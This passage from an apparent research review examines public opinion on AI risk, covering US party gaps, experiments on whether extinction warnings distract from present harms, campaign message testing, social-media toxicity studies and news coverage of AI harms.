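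These figures don't prove that people with one worry are more likely to have the other. If the two worries were unrelated, 52% of people would still hold both (0.73 × 0.71), which is within the possible range of 44% to 71%. The minimum overlap is also smaller if we count only people with stronger worries. Only 38% were *very* concerned about human survival, and the share of the population who were both very concerned and expected fewer jobs could be anywhere from 9% to 38%.

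Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, which apparently draws on YouGov's May poll, has the closest evidence of a link between the worries. Three-quarters of Americans who were very worried about losing jobs to AI were pessimistic about its future impact, compared with about a third of those who were not worried at all. But losing your job is reason enough to be pessimistic about AI's effect on society, even if you don't expect it to kill anybody. In a separate CBS News (2026) survey of 2,500 adults in March, people who wouldn't want AI handling their money or driving their taxi were also more likely to say the military shouldn't use it for analysis, so distrust seems to spread from one use of AI to another.

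Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, has both worries. His main concern is losing his job to self-driving lorries that run day and night. He also brought up *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI ends up.

People who worry more about an AI catastrophe probably also worry more about present harms. This is weak evidence against the distraction hypothesis. If fear of catastrophe reduced concern about present harms, we might expect the people most worried about one to be less worried about the other, and nothing in these polls suggests that they are. But someone who is anxious by temperament may worry about everything and still give less attention to jobs after reading about extinction. Polls taken at one moment can't rule that out.

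Industry critics and safety advocates often treat each other's worry as a rival to their own, but much of the public makes both complaints about the same companies. In a CBS News (2026) poll in mid-May, 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers and 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power, so at least 56% must have thought both. Majorities also thought the companies were trying to make tasks easier (68%) and to advance science and medicine (71%).

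### Is AI a party issue?

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did, but now Democrats worry more. Pew Research Center (2025) traced the change up to last year, Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reported the size of the earlier gap, and Roser gives the latest figures. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

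| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 31% | Mid-40s | Republicans about 15 points higher |
| **2023** | 46% | 59% | Republicans 13 points higher |
| **2025** | 51% | 50% | About level |
| **2026** | 56% | 49% | Democrats 7 points higher |

An obvious explanation is that people trust AI less when the other party is in the White House. Joe Biden was president in 2021 and 2023, and Trump, who favours lighter regulation, has been since January 2025. Several reversals fit this explanation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans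 rose from 45% to 56%. Changes in AI itself are unlikely to explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions.

But which party holds the White House explains only part of this, because Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when their own party was in power. AI companies' closeness to Trump may also matter. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans viewed the companies similarly in 2024, but that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of them.

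The apparent size of the gap today depends heavily on the question asked. One of the widest gaps appears in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll taken between 18 and 21 September.

| View, in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's risks are very serious** (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| **AI is developing too fast** (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
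| **AI could cost someone in my household their job** (Reuters/Ipsos, June) | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| **At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity** (Politico, September) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| **More concerned than excited** (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| **AI needs strict regulation** (Rutgers, July) | 62% | 57% | 5 |

Democrats and Republicans differ most on how bad things are now and whether AI development is going too fast, which are close to being questions about the president's policy. They differ much less on what they want. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of each party called human control and protecting workers highly important, though Republicans cared more about competing with other countries and Democrats more about the environment. Harris and Trump voters differ by only ten points on the fear of extinction, and the "almost certain"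 group is split evenly between them.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is advancing too quickly may be growing. In a YouGov (2026) poll taken around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was. By July, YouGov's figures were 68% and 56%. AP-NORC's 22-point gap in September is wider, but it comes from a different pollster, so it isn't directly comparable. Individual YouGov polls also vary by several points, so two of them aren't enough to establish a trend.

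These polls measured issue polarisation, meaning how far apart people's opinions are. They did not measure hostility between groups, which can be strong when opinions differ by seven points or weak when they differ by fifty. To measure hostility, a pollster would have to ask how people feel about those who disagree with them on AI, for instance whether they would mind having one as a neighbour or think them stupid or dishonest.

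The closest substitute is a question about which party people trust more on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do the better job. If people saw AI as a fight between the parties, they would probably back their own party more firmly. A national poll can't measure hostility between safety advocates and AI sceptics, because hardly anyone in a sample of two thousand belongs to either group.

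Evidence from other countries suggests that opinion on AI need not follow the usual political lines. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed each person pairs of invented policies and asked which was better. The policies varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers mixed these features at random so they could work out how much each one changed people's choices.

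Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The other two policy features had about a quarter of that effect. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant. Left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ in the policies they chose, but choices did vary with whether people thought AI was risky and whether they expected it to affect them personally.

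This doesn't contradict the American party gaps. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation, where Rutgers also found the parties close together, and they asked when Pew found Democrats and Republicans about equally concerned overall. They also combined seven countries and measured left-right ideology rather than party loyalty, so their average might not reveal Americans who take their cue from Trump.

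### How capable the public thinks AI is

The public has no clear view of what AI can do. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 43% said AI's thinking and reasoning were worse than a human's, and 21% said they were about the same. When the Rutgers researchers asked people which of 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, roughly what guessing would produce. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

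Much of the public is fairly sure that AI will turn out badly, even while unsure how capable it is. The most common answer in YouGov's poll was that AI reasons worse than a human, yet 71% of Pew's respondents expected fewer jobs within 20 years, and about two-thirds of Politico's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. The forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were nearly the opposite, in that they mostly agreed about how capable AI would become but disagreed about the danger.

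## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Sceptics who call talk of extinction a distraction rarely say whose attention they mean. Such talk could lead voters, editors, foundations or parliaments to neglect present harms. Evidence about one of these groups reveals little about the others, so the claim is easier to test for each group separately.

| Whose attention | The claim | What would support it |
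|---|---|---|
| **Individuals** | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms | Concern about bias or job losses falls among people who have just read about extinction |
| **News organisations** | Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms | The same outlets cover present harms less as they cover extinction more |
| **Research funders** | Money spent on preventing catastrophe would otherwise have gone to work on present harms | The same donors cut one kind of grant as they increase the other |
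| **Lawmakers** | Time spent on catastrophe would otherwise have gone to present harms | Hearings and bills on present harms become rarer or slower |

Experiments on individuals can test only the first claim. For example, a newspaper could stop reporting on biased hiring software even if all its readers still cared about the subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes the same limit in the best experiments so far.

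### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments on a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

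Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about its immediate harms, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not tone.

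Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood with severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

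People worried more about present harms. In the third experiment, they rated existential risks well below immediate ones on both capability and likelihood, but rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if they took the question literally, since human extinction would presumably have a greater impact than biased software. Perhaps people find it hard to rate the impact of something they don't expect to happen.

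The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. A negative number means the ratings fell, which would support the distraction hypothesis.

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
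|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability (1 to 5)** | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| **Capability (1 to 10)** | | | +0.14 |
| **Likelihood (1 to 10)** | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| **Impact (1 to 10)** | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 remains statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it is in the opposite direction to the one the sceptics would predict. The −0.42 narrowly misses significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051. It is the only result that suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The P value published for that experiment implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either side of +0.11, so a fall of much more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. However, half the people in the second experiment were British, and each person rated only one statement of each kind, whereas people in the third rated them all.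 A British replication would be useful.

Safety advocates have relied heavily on this study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also points out that Hoes called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so she was hardly biased in the safety movement's favour. The point about bias is fair, but the conclusion is too strong. Hoes herself made a weaker claim in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

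One reason for caution is that participants read five headlines once, which is very different from reading about extinction every week for a year. The headlines also raised worry about catastrophe only slightly, which makes it hard to see whether that worry displaces others. The control group had also already lived through 2023, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction were published. If coverage of them had lowered concern about bias, it would have done so in all four groups, and the experiments could not have detected it.

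The other reason is that people rated each worry separately. They can become more worried about one risk without worrying less about another, even though they have limited time and money to act on both. Someone could rate job losses eight out of ten before and after reading about extinction, and still spend their one free evening a month campaigning against superintelligence. A harder test would ask people to divide ten dollars between two charities, one for each kind of risk. Hoes and Gilardi did have participants in the earlier experiments rank outcomes, and offered them a petition for responsible AI, but their published argument that extinction talk does not distract from present harms relies on the separate ratings.

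### Which messages make people act

When people have to choose between warnings about AI, they rank extinction low. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would make people most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and weakest of four randomly selected messages each time.

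Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least with the wording. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI. Their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They don't say who paid for the test. All four accept that AI could cause human extinction and want laws to prevent it, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But Seismic had been telling people since July 2025 that the public cares about AI because of how it affects family and work, and the result suits that strategy.

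The foundation based that claim on its own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Its press release, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), doesn't name a funder either. Sixty percent of respondents were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one. Yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. That ranking may be out of date. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration.

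Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, are concerned about losing control of AI. So about as many people worry about loss of control as about jobs when they rate each concern separately, but the related theme of extinction comes last when they have to choose between concerns. National polls show a similar pattern.

A forced choice has its own weakness because some theme must come last. Respondents have to name a weakest message even if all 18 would move them to sign a petition, or if they would ignore every one. The test therefore shows that extinction is the least persuasive of the six themes, but not that it fails to persuade.

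A British trial offers more direct evidence. Social Change Lab ran the randomised trial with 3,467 adults and published it in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The trial measured participants' willingness to act after they read about different AI harms, and extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. Social Change Lab studies protest movements. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its pitch on Manifund for $52,750 to pay for such research, lists recent funders including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the Climate Emergency Fund and the craigslist Charitable Fund.

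The reason extinction does so badly is less clear. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage most with things that affect their own lives. They think safety advocates are unusual because a warning that everyone might die moved them to act. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports another experiment, in which the most compelling of several stories was a hypothetical one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was set in the future, so extinction may do badly more because readers have no particular person to picture than because it lies in the future.

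Events can change the result too. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In the first, the researchers supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second, they told the story of the attack on Hugging Face instead. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But both the American and the British message tests took place before anyone knew about the attack.

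### Failing to mobilise and crowding out

A theme can fail to mobilise people without drawing attention away from other themes. Suppose campaigners give 100 people a leaflet about extinction and five sign a petition about it, then give another 100 a leaflet about children's safety and 30 sign a petition about that. This shows that extinction mobilises fewer people, but to find out whether it also distracts them, the campaigners need a third group of 100 who read both leaflets. If only 20 of them sign the petition about children, instead of 30, the extinction leaflet has drawn support away from it, but if 30 still sign, it hasn't.

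Neither message test measured whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi came closest, because their participants read about one kind of risk and then rated their concern about another. But those ratings are the only results they report on distraction, and they don't report whether the headlines changed how many people signed the petition.

Messages about extinction persuade hardly anyone, so they are a little less likely to distract the general public from present harms. They could still absorb campaigners' effort, since a group that spends its budget on extinction leaflets has less to spend on leaflets about children. Editors and ministers might also respond to famous scientists warning of extinction, even if most voters don't.

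### News coverage, research money and lawmakers' time

Evidence on the other three claims is thin. On news coverage, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that reporting focused more on risk after ChatGPT appeared, and that journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying which ones. This increase could include more coverage of present harms. Showing that stories about extinction displaced stories about present harms would require counting both in the same outlets over time.

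Data on internet searches are weak evidence against the idea that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, though they measure readers' interest and not what editors publish. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the statement on extinction came out, and rose again in August 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more that August, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. If the two subjects competed for attention, searches for "AI extinction" should have fallen that month.

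Fortune (2026) offers a similar explanation for why Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted so much attention in September. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no public backlash against AI for his warning to build on. By the time Coxon posted, most Americans opposed new data centres. On this account, anger about a present harm helped to spread a warning about extinction. Fortune's explanation doesn't address whether the warning then helped or hurt the campaigns against data centres.

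AI safety has clearly received a lot of research money, but it is much harder to show that other research lost money as a result. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the safety movement over the past decade. One of them is Jaan Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, gives most of its grants to reducing existential risk from AI. A donor with that focus would probably not otherwise have funded work on present harms, such as audits of hiring software.

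Funders who care about present harms have also committed large sums. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* describes Humanity AI, a coalition whose members include the MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla foundations. The grants listed in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* amount to under 4% of that commitment. The coalition made the commitment after the loudest extinction warnings of 2023, so those warnings did not end funding for work on present harms, though the sum might have been larger without them. To show that talk of extinction diverts money, researchers would need to follow individual funders over time and see whether they moved money from one cause to the other, and nobody appears to have done this.

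There is also no good measure of how lawmakers spend their time. A House of Lords committee, quoted in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. This shows that some legislators were wary of distraction, but not that it had happened. The laws collected by Swoboda and colleagues suggest that governments continued to act on deepfakes and bias. But a list of laws omits any bills that officials never had time to draft, which a count of committee hours or parliamentary questions could at least partly reveal.

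Even in that count, committee time spent on independent audits, testing before release or liability for developers would belong in both columns, because these measures could reduce both kinds of harm. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use this overlap by winning support for such rules with talk of jobs and children, then making sure the rules also cover catastrophic risks. They concede that the plan could stall at shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots.

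### Andrew Ng's complaint about message testing

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, objects to this kind of plan. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to his readers in March 2026, he wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. He is worried about organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cited a large study by an unnamed British group, probably Social Change Lab. It found that warnings of extinction had largely failed, while warnings about warfare and the environment did better, and that job losses and harm to children also motivated people to act. He expected a flood of such messages.

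Ng fears that warnings of extinction will lead to bad laws. He compares them to a campaign in which, he says, oil companies spread fear of nuclear power, causing countries to burn more fossil fuel and millions of people to die early from air pollution. He thinks the public already believes data centres harm the environment far more than they do, and he wants federal law to stop states from limiting AI development.

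He is right about what some campaigners are doing. In its pitch, Social Change Lab promised evidence that "AI safety campaigners/advocates and funders can use immediately". Engagious recommends opening with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moving on to Hugging Face, and raising catastrophe only after that. Someone who signs a petition about children's chatbots may not know that its organisers mainly worry about superintelligence.

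But testing a message doesn't make it false, and Ng himself writes that each of these subjects deserves serious attention. People who want to slow AI down are also not the only ones who test messages. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the consultancy Teneo, surveyed the British public, members of parliament and technology professionals on how to win "the AI argument", and concluded that the technology industry had misread the public. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives messaging advice to people who want AI to reduce bias. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post by someone with more than ten years in climate work, recommends that the safety movement copy Climate Outreach, a British organisation that turns audience research into free advice on messages.

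Ng's complaint is also somewhat at odds with the distraction hypothesis. Sceptics accuse safety advocates of talking about extinction when they should talk about jobs, whereas Ng says their real concern is extinction even when they talk about jobs. Both accusations could be true of the same people at different times. But if campaigners follow the message tests, the public will hear more about present harms from the safety movement, and the sceptics' charge will be harder to defend.

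Ng suggests judging campaigners by whether their position is consistent. This is a good test, and the laws they support are a better guide to their consistency than their slogans. A group that recruits parents by talking about chatbots and then lobbies only for limits on training large models has used those parents. If it also works for rules that protect children, it has been honest with them about one of its aims, but it should still tell them about the other.

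## How the dispute looks on social media and in the news

The argument about AI looks far more hostile on social media than in the research papers or opinion polls. How much hostility people see, and who seems to be fighting whom, depends on where they look.

### Reddit

For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, which are Reddit communities with their own moderators and rules. The posts were written between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 15 June 2026. Twenty-one of the subreddits exist to support, oppose or debate AI, and the other four, including r/ChatGPT and r/singularity, discuss AI in general. After the researchers dropped deleted posts and those with almost no text, about 336,000 remained.

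A language model labelled each remaining post as toxic or not, and identified the main target of the toxic ones. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that people would be likely to leave the discussion, so strong criticism of an AI company counted only if it was also insulting.

| Communities | Posts | Toxic | Commonest target of the toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pro-AI (4)** | 14,433 | 35.6% | AI's opponents (67.2%) |
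| **Anti-AI (15)** | 41,447 | 29.1% | AI's supporters (46.5%) |
| **Mixed (2)** | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| **All 21 above** | 64,776 | 30.0% | |
| **General (4)** | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Multiplying the columns shows that about 24% of all posts in the pro-AI communities insult AI's opponents, while about 14% in the anti-AI communities insult its supporters. The second figure comes mostly from the three largest anti-AI subreddits. Toxic posts in the smaller ones tend to attack AI systems instead, as 84.1% do in r/clankers, named after a rude word for robots.

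The gap between 30.0% and 4.4% is reliable. It shrinks only slightly, to 26.3% against 4.4%, when every subreddit counts equally, so it isn't caused by one large, angry community. But the differences among the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed groups could easily be due to chance.

The model's totals are more reliable than its labels for individual posts. Three researchers labelled 766 posts by hand, and the model missed 21% of those they judged toxic. Of the posts the model labelled toxic, the researchers judged 27% not toxic. These errors nearly cancel out in the totals. The study excludes deleted posts, which probably makes Reddit look politer than it was, since moderators presumably delete some of the worst. It also excludes comments, where much of the arguing happens.

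The bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues sort communities by whether they are for or against AI, which groups safety worries with artists' grievances. Both r/AIDangers and r/ArtistHate count as anti-AI. Safety advocates are also a very small part of the anti-AI group. r/AIDangers, the only one of the 15 communities whose name suggests a worry about safety, supplied 3.5% of the anti-AI posts, while r/antiai supplied more than half. So the 29.1% describes people who are angry about AI art and "slop" (low-quality generated content), and is almost no evidence about people who fear extinction.

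Under this scheme, an industry critic who mocks a safety advocate counts as one opponent of AI attacking another. Such attacks seem to be rare on Reddit. On average across the 15 anti-AI subreddits, only 7.8% of toxic posts attacked AI's opponents. That figure would include any mockery of safety advocates, unless the model misclassified them as AI supporters because they think AI is very powerful. Perhaps the two groups seldom meet on Reddit.

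The communities devoted to the fight grew from 124 usable posts in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. The toxic share of posts rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then levelled off. In March 2025, when OpenAI's new image generator set off a row over pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, the number of posts rose by 141% but the toxic share hardly moved. The data stop before the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so they can't show whether those events brought extinction into the argument.

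Outside these communities, people complain about AI without taking a position on it. In *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, Collins (2026) chose three subreddits that are not about AI and grouped the word pairs people used most often when it came up. The data included 8,263 posts and comments from r/antiwork, written between June 2024 and March 2025, and 4,426 from r/professors, written between December 2024 and March 2025. The workers feared replacement, resented having to correct AI's mistakes, and objected to software that reads job applications. One cluster included complaints that AI is replacing programmers as well as complaints that it can't. The professors wrote about cheating and students who leave university unable to think.

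Extinction is not a theme of any of the ten largest clusters in r/antiwork or r/professors. r/antiwork exists to criticise work and professors use r/professors to complain, so neither community is a sample of the public. But their members, who mostly aren't arguing with sceptics or safety advocates, express the worries about jobs and quality that those two groups explain so differently.

### X, Bluesky and Truth Social

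X looks quite different, at least among its influential accounts. Two people on a fellowship about using AI to improve human reasoning posted an exploratory analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. One of them picked about 50 accounts known for serious discussion of AI, traced the accounts they follow, and ranked the results by influence and how much each wrote about AI. The ranking left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. An AI system then used about 400,000 posts written after 1 March 2023 to summarise the views of the top 740 or so accounts, and grouped them into five clusters.

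- **The pragmatic safety establishment** expects AGI within five to ten years and thinks good institutions and engineering can make it safe.
- **The "high P(doom)ers"** think superintelligence kills everyone by default and want an international moratorium.
- **The frontier capability maximisers** want to build AGI by making models bigger, and treat safety as a parallel engineering problem.
- **The open-source democratisers** think the danger lies in a few closed companies controlling AI.
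- **The paradigm sceptics** think language models will not lead to AGI and that present harms deserve more attention.

The Reddit study groups safety advocates with industry critics, while this one splits the safety advocates in two, much as Max Tegmark did, and puts all the sceptics in one group. That group combines capability sceptics and industry critics, although many people are only one or the other. The starting list probably explains some of this. Its compiler said the project studied the AI "in-group", and a search that begins with 50 accounts and follows their links will find the people those accounts take an interest in. An illustrator with a large following among other illustrators might never appear. The analysis doesn't give the size of each cluster, and a ranking built this way couldn't show how common each view is on X even if it did.

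The second fellow compared Bluesky and Truth Social as stand-ins for the American left and right. Each has about two million daily users, many of whom left Twitter for political reasons. The fellows collected about 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social and kept those about AI as a technology. GPT-5 extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each platform. It then looked for overlap in the 3,460 posts on the 30 topics that users of both platforms discussed often.

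It found 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement. These near-equal counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the topics were chosen for being popular on both platforms and the lists contain repeats. GPT-5 also sometimes took jokes or sarcasm literally, so it cited some posts for the opposite of what they meant. The fellow concluded that there was some polarisation over AI, but less than over more familiar political issues, and advised campaigners to build on worries that left and right already share.

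The figures on mood are even less reliable. According to the text, 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, against 15% on Truth Social. A commenter pointed out that the chart above that sentence seemed to show that 64% of Bluesky's claims were *somewhat* negative and 15% of Bluesky's were very negative. If the chart is right, Truth Social, not Bluesky, had the larger share of very negative claims. The other fellow welcomed the correction, called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", and said the Truth Social data weren't very good.

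Both fellows were more confident that Bluesky contains almost nothing favourable to AI. The one who studied the site searched by hand and struggled to find a post that clearly treated AI as a force for good, even though polls show that quite a lot of Americans are mildly positive about AI. Bluesky's users chose the site partly for its politics, and those who like AI may have learned to keep quiet.

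### Catastrophe and present harms in the news

News organisations write much more about present harms than about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest count. It covers English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used GPT-4o to identify and classify the harms. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm, 50.6% covered harms to society, including lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.24%. Environmental harm appeared in only 1.86%, though the study period ended before the big fights over data centres.

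Economic harms alone appeared in more than three times as many articles as extinction did, even though this period included the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, which should have prompted stories about catastrophe. Coverage of extinction can't have displaced much, although the count doesn't show what editors would have printed instead.

Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 harms. They found that about 15% of its labels were plainly wrong, and they reported only the six categories it detected reasonably well. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news.

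Their second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), covers the same period in six countries and uses a different list of risks, which GPT-4o handled better. The researchers sorted the study's 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet. The table compares the outlets furthest to the left and right.

| Share of articles covering the risk | Left | Right | How the examples differed |
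|---|---|---|---|
| **Social, economic and environmental harm** | 36.7% | 25.7% | |
| **Malicious use** | 36.2% | 43.1% | Left: spreading far-right conspiracy theories. Right: governments making AI "woke" |
| **Discrimination and toxic content** | 24.9% | 36.1% | Left: mortgage software that turns down people of colour. Right: chatbots biased against conservatives |
| **Misinformation** | 21.6% | 20.8% | Both: false information in elections |

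The right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination than the left-wing ones, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives, so a reader who saw only the percentages would think the two sides shared a worry.

Another category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", covered a fifth of American articles. It combined capability sceptics' complaints with safety advocates' fears, so its total doesn't show the dispute between them. In left-wing outlets these articles tended to be about what AI couldn't do, such as a chatbot whose guardrails broke easily, while in right-wing outlets they tended to be about AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity. Allaham and colleagues noticed this difference by reading examples and did not count it, but in the 27-country study existential risk also appeared more often in right-wing outlets (9.1% of articles) than in left-wing ones (6.8%). Joe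 Biden was president throughout, and the left-right differences in both studies may have changed since.

North American news is gloomier about AI than news elsewhere, but it is also gloomier in general. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to extract the "moral" of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They compared these with 4,000 articles that mentioned AI but weren't mainly about it. In North America, about 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of the comparison articles. In the other regions, no more than 15% of the AI articles were negative.

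North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a warning as their moral. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the articles were, the gap fell to 5.0 points. They conclude that the caution comes largely from a general habit of negative reporting. That is probably right, but the adjustment may go too far, because a warning about AI itself makes an article more negative.

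Articles about AI risks rose from 0.31% of all Wall Street Journal articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). That count is for investors and doesn't separate articles about copyright lawsuits from those about existential risk.

### Whom journalists quote

Sceptics complain that journalists take AI companies at their word, and the evidence on sources partly supports them. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The Times tended to call industry insiders experts on what AI can do, and to present academics and campaigners as sceptics or contrarians regardless of what they had said. A 2018 British study, described in the Reuters Institute's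 *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that 33% of sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

Barakat sampled one newspaper over three months, and the number of articles isn't given. The category of industry sources also includes people who disagree with each other. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and thinks AI may kill everyone, would count as an industry source, and so would someone selling office software. A high share of industry sources could therefore mean more advertising, more alarm, or both.

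An article's tone does seem to depend on whom it quotes. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. The coverage was generally cautious and dealt more with everyday uses and current effects than with speculation about the future. It was more positive when the only people discussing a product were its makers or sellers. This study has the most careful coding of the news studies, since people did it and agreed closely with one another, but it describes newspapers before ChatGPT.

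The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examines the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. It found less plain hype than one might have expected. A recurring theme was "open-ended technological inevitability", roughly the idea that AI is coming whatever anyone does, though nobody knows how it will turn out. Safety advocates who want a halt and industry critics who want people to refuse AI both have reason to dislike that idea.

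### "Doomers" and "deniers"

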